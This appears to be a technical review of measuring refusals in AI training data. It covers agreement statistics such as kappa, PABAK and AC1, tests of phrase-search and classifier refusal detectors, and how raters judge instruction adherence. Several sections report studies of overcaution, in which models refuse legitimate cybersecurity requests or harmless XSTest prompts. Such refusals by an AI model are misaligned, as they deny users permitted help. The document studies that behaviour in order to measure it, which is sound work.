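| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Agreement on refusals | 0.50 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Agreement on non-refusals | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

**Prevalence-adjusted kappa**, often abbreviated PABAK, replaces the chance agreement in kappa's formula with the agreement expected from raters who choose evenly among the categories. With two categories that is always 0.50, so the formula reduces to $2p_o - 1$, which gives no information beyond the percentage of agreement, $p_o$. The rare-refusal sample scores 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96.

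*RupeeBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models' financial guidance, had validators check translations into Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. It reported PABAK instead of Cohen's kappa because the validators had judged almost all the translations acceptable, and it described the PABAK values as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. With two categories, that label requires a PABAK of only 0.81, or 90.5% agreement, which, as noted earlier, raters can reach without reading anything.

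**Gwet's AC1.** AC1 keeps the form of kappa but rests on a different account of chance. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, explain the reasoning. Each rater is certain about some items and flips a fair coin for the others. Coin flips produce agreement half of the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which at least one rater flipped. Nobody can observe that share. Gwet estimates it from how evenly the raters divided their labels, as $4\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average of the two raters' refusal rates. Chance agreement is therefore

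$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

In the rare-refusal sample $\pi$ is 0.02, so $p_e$ is 0.039 and AC1 is (0.98 − 0.039)/(1 − 0.039), or 0.98.

The estimate is hard to believe in some cases. In the balanced sample, it implies that on every response at least one rater chose a label at random, although the two agreed on 98% of them. An even split between labels may only mean that half the responses are refusals. Vach and Gerke add that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is also the rate at which two raters with the same refusal rate would *disagree* if they labelled independently. AC1 thus compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive.

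de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, recommend reporting agreement on positive and negative ratings separately. For refusals, agreement is twice the number of responses both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags from both raters. The rare-refusal sample gives 2 × 2/(4 + 4) = 0.50, so if one rater flags a response, there is a 50% chance that the other rater flagged it too. For non-refusals, the same calculation gives 2 × 194/(196 + 196) = 0.99.

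These two figures are easy to understand and show where the raters disagree. They do not correct for chance, so they need to be reported with the prevalence of refusals. Raters who flagged half of all responses at random would also score about 0.50 on refusals, whereas raters who flagged 2% at random would score about 0.02. When refusals are rare, chance produces almost no overlap, so kappa roughly measures how much the raters' flags overlap. In this case, kappa is 0.49, very close to the agreement on refusals of 0.50.

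### Is a low kappa a flaw or a warning?

Critics of kappa argue that equally accurate raters should not get a worse score just because one category is rare. Gwet calculated the scores of two raters who each correctly label 90% of positive items and 90% of negative ones. They agree on 82% of items at every prevalence. Their kappa is 0.64 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.39 at 10% and 0.07 at 1%, while their AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.78 over the same range. Gwet prefers the AC1 figures, arguing that accurate raters should score highly.

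Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, plotted similar curves for several levels of rater accuracy. In every scenario, kappa was visibly lower once one category made up more than 60% of the items, while AC1 stayed close to the observed agreement. They suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. They calculated the curves from the formulas, using assumed values for the raters' accuracy. The curves show how the two coefficients behave, but not which behaviour an auditor should want.

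In Gwet's own example, the kappa of 0.07 is a better guide to the quality of the labels than the AC1 of 0.78. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are refusals. Each rater flags 9 of the 10 refusals and 99 of the 990 acceptable responses, so about 92% of each rater's flags are wrong. A developer who deleted the rows one rater flagged would remove 99 good examples to get rid of 9 bad ones.

Vach and Gerke defend kappa with a general version of this argument. They hold that high agreement is easy to reach when one label dominates, so a sensible measure should set a stricter standard for the raters in that case. In their example, two raters both use one label 90% of the time and agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. In the table above, AC1 rounds to 0.96 both for two raters who have no refusals in common and for two who have 98 out of 100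 in common. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* adds a defence from epidemiology, concluding that under certain conditions kappa indicates how much labelling errors weaken the associations researchers later measure with those labels.

The real data that critics present support AC1 less than the critics suggest. Zec and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed unanimously on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities for 48 of the trials (84%). Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, and Zec and colleagues treat the low kappa as an artefact. But one evaluator classified 4 trials as community-randomised, another classified 6, and the third classified none. Together with the 48 unanimous trials, these totals imply that nine trials received the community label from at least one evaluator and only one of the nine received it from two,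 so the evaluators almost never agreed on which trials were community-randomised. On another question, about trial design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78, although Zec and colleagues themselves say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

Wongpakaran and colleagues compared kappa and AC1 on diagnoses of personality disorders. Four pairs of raters assessed between 8 and 19 patients each for 12 disorders. Kappa ranged from 0 to 1.00 and AC1 from 0.75 to 1.00. The researchers, who include Gwet, count it in AC1's favour that its values stayed close to the percentage of agreement. That is an advantage only if the percentage was already a good measure, in which case it needed little correction. The samples are also tiny. For antisocial personality disorder, one pair had an AC1 of 0.87 and a kappa of 0.44, and the difference depends on three patients. Both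 raters diagnosed one of them, and only one rater diagnosed each of the other two.

The same conflict appears in studies of language models. Rehman and colleagues compared their model judge with human annotators on whether retrieved passages supported the statements in an answer. In one experiment, agreement was 93%, AC1 was 0.93 and kappa was −0.01. They call the agreement very strong, but they also observe that the judge and the annotators seldom identified the same unsupported statements. Finding such statements is a large part of the judge's job. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) instead interprets its low kappas for one label as a sign that three language models did not agree on which answers deserved it, even though they agreed on most answers because they almost never applied it.

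An analogy from De Vet and colleagues shows why both camps can seem right. Scales that are off by half a kilogram are fine for weighing adults but can't tell one newborn from another, because newborns' weights differ much less. Percentage agreement is like the half-kilogram error, and kappa is like the ability to tell the babies apart. De Vet and colleagues conclude that a clinician who wants to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis should use the category-specific figures.

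For an audit that looks for rare refusals, the defenders have the stronger case, because the audit needs raters to agree on which responses are refusals, not only that most responses are fine. But a low kappa from a small sample does not show that raters are bad at this. In the rare-refusal sample, the interval from 0 to 0.98 is compatible with almost any level of skill, so the sample has not shown whether these raters can tell refusals from other responses.

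Kappa's labels also don't apply to AC1. Wongpakaran and colleagues report a kappa of 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.75 for the same ratings of schizoid personality disorder. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first value is "moderate" agreement and the second is "substantial". Vach and Gerke say that the scale should not be applied to AC1, and Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) agree in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Vach and Gerke leave open the possibility that AC1 could be useful with its own scale.

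### Judging a reported kappa

The full table of the raters' labels is the most useful thing a report can include. With two raters and a yes-or-no question, the table has only four counts. Readers can use them to calculate every measure discussed above and see whether one rater flags more than the other.

When a report gives only kappa and the observed agreement, a reader can still recover the chance agreement:

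$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), for example, had three experts check a model's annotations of 25 records of AI agents at work. The experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067. The paper attributes the low kappa to the large majority of correct annotations and uses prevalence-adjusted kappa to show that disagreements were rare. Under the kappa formula, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.92. If the experts flagged errors at similar rates, each flagged about 4% of the annotations, and only about one flag in ten matched another expert's. This reconstruction is rough because the published figures combine several comparisons, but it suggests that the experts accepted most of the annotations and rarely agreed on which ones were wrong.

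The prevalence in the labelled sample may differ from the prevalence in the full dataset. Bland warns that if an auditor has enriched the sample with suspicious rows, kappa will be higher than in the full dataset. Under Bland's model, a kappa of 0.93 in a sample that is half refusals would correspond to about 0.40 in a dataset where 1.28% of rows are refusals. The drop could be smaller if most rows in the full dataset are easy to label. For similar reasons, Geijer and colleagues advise comparing kappas from different studies only in broad terms.

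The interval around kappa matters most when refusals are rare, because its precision then depends far more on the number of flagged responses than on the sample size. At the rates in the rare-refusal sample, narrowing the interval to 0.10 either side of kappa would require about 4,900 responses.

The same labels can be good enough for one purpose but not another. If the developer wants only a rough estimate of how many responses are refusals, the rare-refusal sample may be good enough, since each rater flagged 2%, although both could have missed some. If the developer plans to delete every flagged row, someone should first recheck the disputed responses, which make up half of each rater's flags. The labels are least suitable for testing an automatic refusal detector. A detector that reproduced B's labels exactly would have a precision and recall of 100% when measured against B, but 50% against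 A.

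## How well automatic refusal detectors match human labels

Researchers test an automatic search for refusal phrases by running it on responses that people have already labelled. In five recent tests, phrase searches matched the human labels on 68% to over 95% of responses, with very different errors. One search flagged 35 of 130 acceptable responses as refusals, while another missed 41 of 94 real refusals. Classifiers and language models did better than phrase searches in direct comparisons, but their labels also differ from people's on responses that help only partly.

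### How a phrase search works

Phrase searches use regular expressions such as this one, which matches six phrases, from "i can't help" to "i cannot provide":

`\bi (can't|cannot) (help|assist|provide)\b`

The vertical bars separate alternatives, and each `\b` marks the edge of a word. Without the first `\b`, the pattern would also match "Naomi cannot help on Saturday", because "Naomi" ends in "i".

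Before searching, the program normalises the text. It converts everything to lower case and replaces curly apostrophes with straight ones, because a computer treats "can’t" and "can't" as different words. On four invented responses, the pattern then gives these results:

| Prompt | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a name for my bakery. | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Hit |
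| Write a shop's reply to a customer who has lost her receipt. | "Dear Ms Ortiz, I cannot provide a refund without a receipt, but I can offer store credit." | False alarm |
| Write a letter contesting my parking fine. | "I'm not able to write letters of this kind." | Miss |
| Write a letter contesting my parking fine. | "Every parking dispute is different, and a local advice centre will know the rules in your area." | Miss |

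The developer can fix the first miss by adding "I'm not able to" to the pattern. The second miss is a soft refusal with no phrase worth adding, because a good answer to another prompt could use the same words.

Longer lists group their phrases into families. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) published the patterns they used to count refusals of cybersecurity requests. The table shows a phrase from each family and an invented, acceptable sentence that would match it.

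| Family | Phrase | Acceptable sentence that matches |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | "I'm unable to" | "I'm unable to attend on Friday." |
| Apology | "I apologize, but I" | "I apologize, but I will be ten minutes late." |
| Policy | "violates safety guidelines" | "The scaffolding violates safety guidelines." |
| Warning | "potentially malicious" | "Delete any potentially malicious attachments." |

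Developers who copy a published list of refusal patterns should test it first. Campbell and colleagues print one pattern as `i can't help|assist|provide`, without brackets, presumably as shorthand. A program that used it as written would flag every response containing the word "provide", because the bars would separate three complete patterns.

A detector can search the whole response or only its opening. Searching only the opening avoids flagging a letter that contains an apology further down, but it misses a refusal that follows a few polite sentences. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that a model's first few words usually show whether it is refusing. They trace the refusal detector of JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, to a 2023 list of openings such as "I'm sorry". Researchers compiled that list to score attempts to break through models' safety training,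 not to clean training data.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers may mention refusing in its reasoning and then answer anyway. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, therefore removed the reasoning from some models' output before checking the answer for refusal phrases.

### Similar kappas, opposite errors

Two studies from 2026 each tested a phrase search on 200 responses. Campbell and colleagues used requests that student teams had made to language models while defending computer systems in a competition, so every request was legitimate. Three of the researchers labelled the responses independently (Fleiss' kappa 0.80), and the majority label served as the reference.

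Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design toxic proteins. Two annotators labelled a sample of the responses, agreeing with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, and settled their differences by discussion. The automatic refusal detector searched the whole of each response for 31 phrases from HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

The published rates imply these counts:

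| | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals according to people | 70 | 94 |
| Responses flagged by the search | 100 | 57 |
| Real refusals flagged | 65 | 53 |
| False alarms | 35 | 4 |
| Missed refusals | 5 | 41 |
| Precision | 65% | 93% |
| Recall | 93% | 56% |
| Agreement with people | 80% | 77.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The cybersecurity counts are from the earlier worked example of kappa, with the search as rater A and the human majority as rater B. Although the two searches have similar kappas, a developer who deleted every flagged row would lose many good examples with the first search and keep many refusals with the second.

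The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. A good answer to a security question may well describe files as "potentially malicious", which is one of the warning phrases. The protein prompts told the model to reply only with a sequence of letters, so a compliant response contained little or no English that could include a refusal phrase. Most of the misses in that study came from models that declined indirectly.

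False alarms could also affect the main finding of the cybersecurity study. Campbell and colleagues report that models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. Answers to prompts with those words are more likely to contain the warning phrases, so false alarms may account for some of the gap. The researchers call their refusal rates upper bounds but consider the patterns in them valid. That is true only if false alarms are about equally common for both kinds of prompt.

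Both searches would have lower precision where refusals are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 responses with 300 refusals, a search with the cybersecurity study's error rates would flag about 2,890 responses, of which 280 would be refusals, a precision of about 10%. A search with the biosecurity study's error rates would flag about 535 responses and find 170 of the refusals, leaving 130 in the data.

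Such projections assume that a detector's error rates stay the same across sets of responses. In the cybersecurity study, they must have differed even between the sample and the full dataset. The search flagged 27% of the acceptable responses in the sample. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 27% of all 2,390 responses, but it flagged only 12.2%.

Campbell and colleagues describe the 200 responses as randomly sampled, but 100 of them were flagged, and a random sample should have contained about 24 flagged responses. Perhaps they drew 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses. If so, the 65% precision would still apply to the full dataset, but recall would be about 64% rather than 93%, because 5 refusals among the 100 unflagged responses in the sample would mean about 105 missed refusals among the 2,099 unflagged responses in the full dataset.

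### Broad patterns and one-sided checks

In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report the highest agreement between a phrase search and people, "over 95% of sampled cases". They trained models to forget a topic, such as the author Stephen King, and rewarded them for replying that they didn't know. They used a long regular expression to detect those replies. They do not report how many replies were checked, how many people checked them, or what share were refusals. If nearly all were refusals, a detector could reach 95% agreement by flagging every reply.

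The published pattern would be a poor choice for ordinary training data. It flags "You should check the tyre pressure" because it treats "should check" as a sign that the model lacks information. It also has no word boundaries, so it can match part of a word. One part of the pattern matches "no" followed at any distance by words such as "information". Because "casino" ends in "no", a paragraph about a casino that later mentions visitor information counts as a refusal.

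The pattern can also miss blunt refusals. Zhang and colleagues list "I cannot provide an answer to that" among the replies it recognises, but the printed version accepts only "can't" in that phrase. These faults may have mattered little for short replies about one topic, but they would produce many false alarms in a collection of household advice.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, compared a phrase search with a classifier they had trained to recognise refusals. The search looked for Chinese openings such as "As an AI assistant". It flagged 24.5% of responses from the model Qwen, while the classifier flagged 29.5%. People then checked 100 responses that only the classifier had flagged, and 98 were refusals.

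This is good evidence that the phrase search missed refusals. If the 98% holds for all the responses that only the classifier flagged, the missed refusals make up at least 4.9% of the dataset. The search's recall would then be at most about 83%, even if everything it flagged was a refusal.

The check provides much less evidence about the classifier. Nobody checked responses that only the phrase search had flagged, which might have included refusals the classifier missed. Nobody checked responses on which the two methods agreed, either, so errors common to both would have gone unnoticed. Checking disagreements is an efficient way to choose between two detectors, but it can't measure the precision or recall of either one.

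### Classifiers and language models as judges

Quan and colleagues also ran two model judges on their 200 labelled responses. One was OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no special training for the task. The other was a small open model from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and had been trained on human judgments of refusals.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using 50 hand-labelled responses to harmful requests. The responses came from a model that reasons before answering, and the judge was a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The published accuracies imply that half the responses were refusals.

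| Test | Detector | Missed refusals | False alarms | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | Phrase search | 41 of 94 | 4 of 106 | 77.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 10 of 94 | 2 of 106 | 94% |
| | SORRY-Bench judge | 7 of 94 | 13 of 106 | 90% |
| Yang and colleagues | Phrase search | 16 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 68% |
| | Llama Guard | 4 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 86% |

In both tests the phrase search raised few false alarms but missed many refusals, and the model judges found most of those it missed. The test by Yang and colleagues is small. The phrase search found 9 of 25 refusals, so the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 20% to 55%. Even at 55% recall, nearly half of the refusals would stay in the data.

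Quan and colleagues chose the SORRY-Bench judge for their study partly because its kappa with the agreed labels, 0.80, was close to the annotators' kappa with each other, 0.81. That comparison is too generous to the judge. The annotators disagreed on 19 responses, and if their discussion settled each one in favour of one annotator, they made 19 errors between them, or fewer than ten each on average. The judge made 20 errors and GPT-4o made 12.

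They ruled out GPT-4o as too expensive for the roughly 20,000 judgments their study needed. Cost matters less to an auditor who needs judgments on only a few hundred rows. The cheaper judge's errors changed their final measure of risk by at most 1.5 percentage points. Later stages of their test discarded any response that lacked a plausible protein, which removed most of the refusals the judge had missed. A text dataset usually has no such second filter, so a refusal that the judge misses is likely to remain.

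#### Safety classifiers and harmless prompts

Llama Guard did well on harmful requests because a harmful response usually means the model complied. With a harmless prompt, a helpful answer and a refusal are both safe, so a classifier that looks for harm can't tell them apart.

Nguyen and colleagues compared string matching with Llama Guard on responses to 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test set in which some safe requests resemble dangerous ones. For one version of Google's Gemma model, string matching classified 36% of the responses as refusals and Llama Guard classified none. For another version, the figures were 31.6% and 0.8%.

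They use these results to argue that string matching is the better tool for finding refusals of harmless prompts. They add that anyone can reproduce its results, which is harder with a company's model as the judge. They also cite a 2025 study in which string matching closely agreed with three hired annotators on XSTest and another test set, OKTest.

This is good evidence against using a harm classifier to find refusals, but weaker evidence against using a classifier or language model that judges refusal directly. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their results with human labels, so the gap between 36% and zero does not show that 36% is correct. They had also trained the models on examples of refusals, and they acknowledge that string matching depends on models refusing in standard phrases. For the original Gemma model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, string matching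 found fewer refusals than Llama Guard (0.4% vs. 3.2%).

#### Combining several judges

Howard and colleagues labeled each response by majority vote of three classifiers. These were WildGuard, which has a separate label for refusals, and two newer models, Shieldstral and Qwen3Guard.

Voting helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, but only 90% if they all made the same mistakes. Voting can't correct an error that all the judges share, such as treating a request for clarification as a refusal, so a panel needs testing against human labels just as a single judge does.

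### Where people disagree

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers independently labelled responses to all 450 XSTest prompts, 200 of which are unsafe. All three agreed on 401 responses. On those, WildGuard matched their labels 96.3% of the time (kappa 0.93), and a phrase search matched them 90% of the time (kappa 0.80).

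Leaving out the other 49 responses made the test easier. WildGuard matched the majority label on only 89.5% of the full set, which implies that it matched it on fewer than half of the disputed responses.

WildGuard's labels matched the annotators' on 96.3% of the 401 responses on which all the annotators agreed. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of responses, but these figures include the disputed responses, so they are not directly comparable with WildGuard's. Joad and colleagues nonetheless conclude from them that WildGuard is at least as consistent with the annotators as the annotators are with one another.

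A fairer comparison uses each annotator's labels separately:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.0% | 94.9% | 90.0% |
| Phrase search | 87.6% | 84.1% | 86.9% |

The two detectors scored equally well against annotator 1's labels, but WildGuard scored almost 11 points higher against annotator 2's. A test with a single annotator therefore partly measures how closely the detector's labels match that person's view of what counts as a refusal.

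Most of the disputed responses were partial answers or requests for more information. When a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model replied with a question about what food the friend liked. Another user wanted to get rid of bed bugs, and the model replied that as an AI it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information. A third asked why black olives were so much weaker than men, and the model replied with an objection to the comparison. WildGuard labelled all three responses as refusals.

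Joad and colleagues regard such cases as ambiguous, not as systematic errors by the classifier. In an audit, whether a case is ambiguous or a systematic error depends on the written rules. If clarifying questions are acceptable under the rules, a detector that flags them makes the same error every time. The bed bug response is a refusal under von Recum and colleagues' definition because it declines part of the request. Under a rule based on whether the response delivers the requested content, it could be labeled either way.

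Precise rules can reduce these disputes. Li and colleagues refined their rules in pilot rounds, and two raters using them then agreed on whether each of 100 validation responses complied fully, partly or not at all. The requests were openly harmful, though, which makes most cases clearer. When Li and colleagues later labelled 3,200 responses from 16 models, only 4% were partial compliance. A dataset with more partly compliant responses would be a harder test of the rules.

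Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for that larger job, after checking that it agreed with the raters' final labels on 95 of the 100 responses, with a kappa of 0.86. They also had it separate explicit refusals from implicit ones, in which the reader must infer that the model is declining. It matched the human labels on 76 of 77 refusals. The published kappa implies that only four or five of the 77 were implicit, so the result is limited evidence that a language model can recognise implicit refusals.

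### Refusals without a refusal phrase

Some responses replace the requested content with something safer. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal for "safe completions", which address the user's underlying need but leave out harmful details. A user who asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door might receive a helpful explanation of how locksmiths verify ownership. This response contains no statement of refusal, so a search for refusal phrases will miss it.

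Language models also judge such substitutions less reliably. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels in 75 of 77 cases (kappa 0.93) on whether a refusal contained an apology, but in only 64 (kappa 0.61) on whether the response supplied a substantive alternative to what the user wanted.

None of the five tests of phrase searches gives separate results for safe completions, so they do not show how much these responses reduced recall. Phrase searches are still useful, because Li and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests were mostly explicit across the 16 models, which included GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. A safe completion of a harmless prompt could be harder to notice, because the auditor has less reason to suspect that anything is missing.

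Other refusals contain no text, so a search of the response text can't find them. For 2% of the requests in that study (about 64), the provider's system returned an error showing that a safety filter had blocked the request. A generation program might store these as empty rows or skip them, and if it skips them, the finished dataset will have no record of the blocked prompts.

If developers save the provider's status message with each response, they can count exactly how many requests the provider's filter blocked. This method misses refusals written as ordinary text, which made up the great majority in the study by Li and colleagues. Finding those still required a person or a program to read the response.

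### Using a detector on different data

A detector that performs well in a published test may perform differently on responses from a different model. Liu and colleagues trained their classifier only on responses from Qwen, then used it on four Chinese models. They measured initial refusal rates of about 7% for DeepSeek and nearly 50% for Hunyuan. They warn that models phrase refusals differently and that the classifier may recognise some models' refusals better than others. Some of the difference between the two rates could therefore come from the classifier.

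Quan and colleagues drew their 200 responses from 32 models, or about six from each. The sample was large enough to estimate the detector's average accuracy, but six responses are far too few to show whether it worked on a particular model.

A list of English phrases will not match a refusal written in Chinese, and translating the list may not help much if Chinese speakers decline in different ways. Liu and colleagues wrote Chinese rules for their study, but by the estimate above, those rules still missed at least a sixth of the refusals.

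These tests differ most from an ordinary audit in their prompts. Most of them used requests that were harmful or sounded dangerous, whereas training data often consists of harmless requests. The refusals in that data may be of the "cannot" kind, such as a reply that no photo is attached. Searching for phrases about policy and misuse won't find that reply, and a classifier trained mainly on refusals of harmful requests may not recognise it either. The test by Zhang and colleagues did cover replies that claim ignorance, but only on topics the model had learned to avoid.

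Howard and colleagues describe a way to adapt a phrase list to a particular generator. They collected responses from each model, used WildGuard to label the refusals, and looked for openings missing from the existing list. They kept only openings that rarely appeared in responses WildGuard labeled acceptable. The new phrases therefore depend on what WildGuard labels as a refusal, which may include clarifying questions. An auditor could follow the same steps with human labels, then measure the revised list's precision and recall on responses not used to choose the phrases.

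## How consistently raters judge instruction adherence

Raters agree most when a question is narrow and has a checkable answer. They agree much less on whether a response is complete, stays within its task or is ready to use. In six studies from 2024 to 2026, agreement coefficients between people labelling the same items ranged from 0.93 to slightly below zero. Some of the low figures come from samples in which nearly every response was acceptable, which pushes kappa down, but others reflect real disagreement about what the task required.

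Model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. When people agree poorly, that standard is easy to meet, and even a judge that approves every response can sometimes meet it.

### Four ways to ask the question

Suppose a user writes: "Remind my flatmates to put the bins out tonight. Sound friendly, use at most 20 words and don't say whose turn it is." A model responds:

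> "Hi all! Bin day is tomorrow, so please could the bins go out tonight? Sam did it last week. Thank you so much!"

The message is friendly, but it has 23 words. Raters could disagree about whether it breaks the rule about turns, because it doesn't name the person whose turn it is but implies that it isn't Sam's. The table shows how a strict and a lenient rater might score it under four designs.

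| Design | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| One question: does the response follow the prompt? | No | Yes, near enough |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Checklist: friendly; 20 words or fewer; no mention of whose turn | Yes, no, no (1 of 3) | Yes, no, yes (2 of 3) |
| Program that counts the words | Fail (23 words) | Fail (23 words) |

A single question is quick, but the answers don't show why these raters disagree. A scale shows how far apart they are, so weighted kappa can give partial credit for near misses, but it doesn't show the reason either. The checklist shows that the raters agree about the tone and the length and differ only over Sam. The program gives the same result every time, but it can't judge friendliness, and a search for the word "turn" would miss the hint about Sam.

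Two well-known benchmarks use the last two designs. InFoBench splits each of its 500 instructions into separate requirements, 4.5 on average. IFEval uses 25 types of constraint that a program can test. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, compared IFEval's constraints with those in real requests to AI assistants. Only 6.3% of the real constraints belonged to one of IFEval's types, so an auditor who relied on its tests would not check most of what users ask for.

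How a checklist is scored also changes the result. In the same study, GPT-4 met 91.9% of the constraints but met every constraint in only 78.8% of the requests. Agreement between raters also falls when it is measured over whole checklists. If two raters agree on 90% of constraints and their disagreements are scattered at random, they will agree on every constraint in only 73% of responses with three constraints. A report should therefore state whether its agreement figure refers to constraints or to whole responses.

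### What the rating studies found

The six studies gave their raters different tasks:

- Ghosh and Chan (2024), in *LL-INSTRUCT*, had ten experts check generated exercises for English-language tests.
- Ferraz and colleagues collected labels from two groups of crowd workers on whether responses met each constraint, then labelled the same constraints themselves.
- In *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), three crowd workers decided whether responses complied with rules in OpenAI's published guidelines for its models.
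- Five researchers in AI for chemistry graded a drug-discovery assistant for *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026).
- Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, asked six people to choose the better of two customer-service conversations on a criterion such as friendliness.
- Three people scored answers from a Danish encyclopedia's question-answering system for *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026).

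| Study | Raters | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and Chan | 5 pairs | 50 exercises per pair | Alpha 0.93 (factual or not), 0.78 (output correct), 0.67 (input fits instruction), 0.52 (explanation), 0.49 (validity) |
| Ferraz and colleagues | 2 crowd labels, 1 expert label | 982 constraints | Alpha 0.61 for all three labels; kappa 0.44 for the crowd labels |
| Granqvist and colleagues | 5 | 30 responses | Fleiss' kappa 0.63 (completeness), 0.12 to 0.27 (three other criteria) |
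| Hussain and Nielbo | 3 | 100 answers | Alpha 0.60 (retrieved sources), 0.50 (relevance), 0.01 (faithfulness to sources) |
| Chang and colleagues | 2 panels of 3 | 75 pairs of conversations per panel | Alpha 0.35 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 3 | 60 responses | Kappa 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02 |

In the English-test study, the same experts produced all five figures, so the differences show how much agreement depends on the question. The experts almost always agreed on whether an exercise tested factual knowledge. Agreement was 0.78 on whether the output was correct given the instruction, the rating closest to instruction adherence. They agreed least on validity, where they chose between "valid and ready", "valid" but in need of editing, and "invalid". Each figure is an average over five pairs of raters, so one pair could have agreed much less than the others.

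Splitting prompts into separate requirements does not guarantee high agreement. Crowd workers in the study by Ferraz and colleagues judged constraints one by one, and their kappa was only 0.44. Real users ask for things like a "funny" tone, which people can judge differently. The alpha of 0.61 is higher because it includes the researchers' own labels. Those labels were not fully independent, since the researchers rechecked the 28.3% of constraints on which the crowd workers and two model judges did not all agree.

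In the customer-service study, all three raters on a panel made the same choice for 77 of the 150 pairs, or 51%. If they had chosen by tossing coins, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. Agreement was higher on one panel (alpha of 0.45) than on the other (0.24), so a study with only one of the panels would have given a different impression. The raters compared whole conversations and did not judge whether a response followed its prompt, so these results are only a rough guide to agreement on adherence.

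#### Does prevalence explain the SpecEval result?

Ahmed and colleagues attribute their low kappas (0.23, 0.01 and −0.02) to the sample, in which most responses were compliant. Bland's formula, from the earlier section on interpreting kappa, can test this explanation. Two raters who are each right 95% of the time would reach a kappa of about 0.73 if 80% of responses complied, and about 0.45 if 95% did. Even 0.45 is well above the kappas in the study.

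The exact share of compliant responses in the sample matters because kappa is imprecise with only 60 items. In the main part of the study, OpenAI's model rated 76% of its own responses compliant with the guidelines. If the human sample was similar, kappas near zero mean that the raters mostly marked different responses as violations. If compliance was closer to 95%, the sample contained about three violations, too few to show whether the raters could recognise them. The four counts for each pair of raters would show which case applies.

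### Why raters differ

One ambiguous criterion for the drug-discovery assistant was whether it stayed within its intended scope and used its capabilities appropriately. One expert marked 1 of the 30 responses "below target" and another marked 13, so they could have agreed on at most 18. All five experts had the same written definition on the screen, so they evidently interpreted it differently.

Raters also bring standards from their own work. Some experts in the English-test study objected to exercises that asked a student to identify the tense of a sentence, because real tests usually offer a list of options. Others accepted them. The rules did not specify whether "ready" meant ready for any learner or for a professional exam.

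Two raters can notice the same small violation and give it different weight. Granqvist and colleagues found seven responses that their model judge rated less complete than the majority of experts did. Four of them left out a column showing how similar each new molecule was to the original. For two of those four, a human rater noted the omission and still chose "complete". The model judge applied the written requirements literally, while the experts considered whether the response was useful. A rule stating how many omissions a "complete" response could have would have removed this source of disagreement.

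Whether a response follows its prompt is separate from whether it is good or true. If a prompt asks for one sentence about the capital of Australia, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" meets the length limit but is false. A rater who can give only one label has to decide whether adherence or accuracy matters more.

Separate labels help only if raters apply them separately. Granqvist and colleagues defined structural clarity as presentation alone, regardless of content. In all four cases where their model judge and the majority of experts differed on this criterion, the judge gave the higher rating. It even gave a "clear" rating to a response that was only a neatly formatted error message. The experts seem to have rated the layout lower because the content failed. The judge was right under the written definition, but a definition that gives an error message the top rating may need changing.

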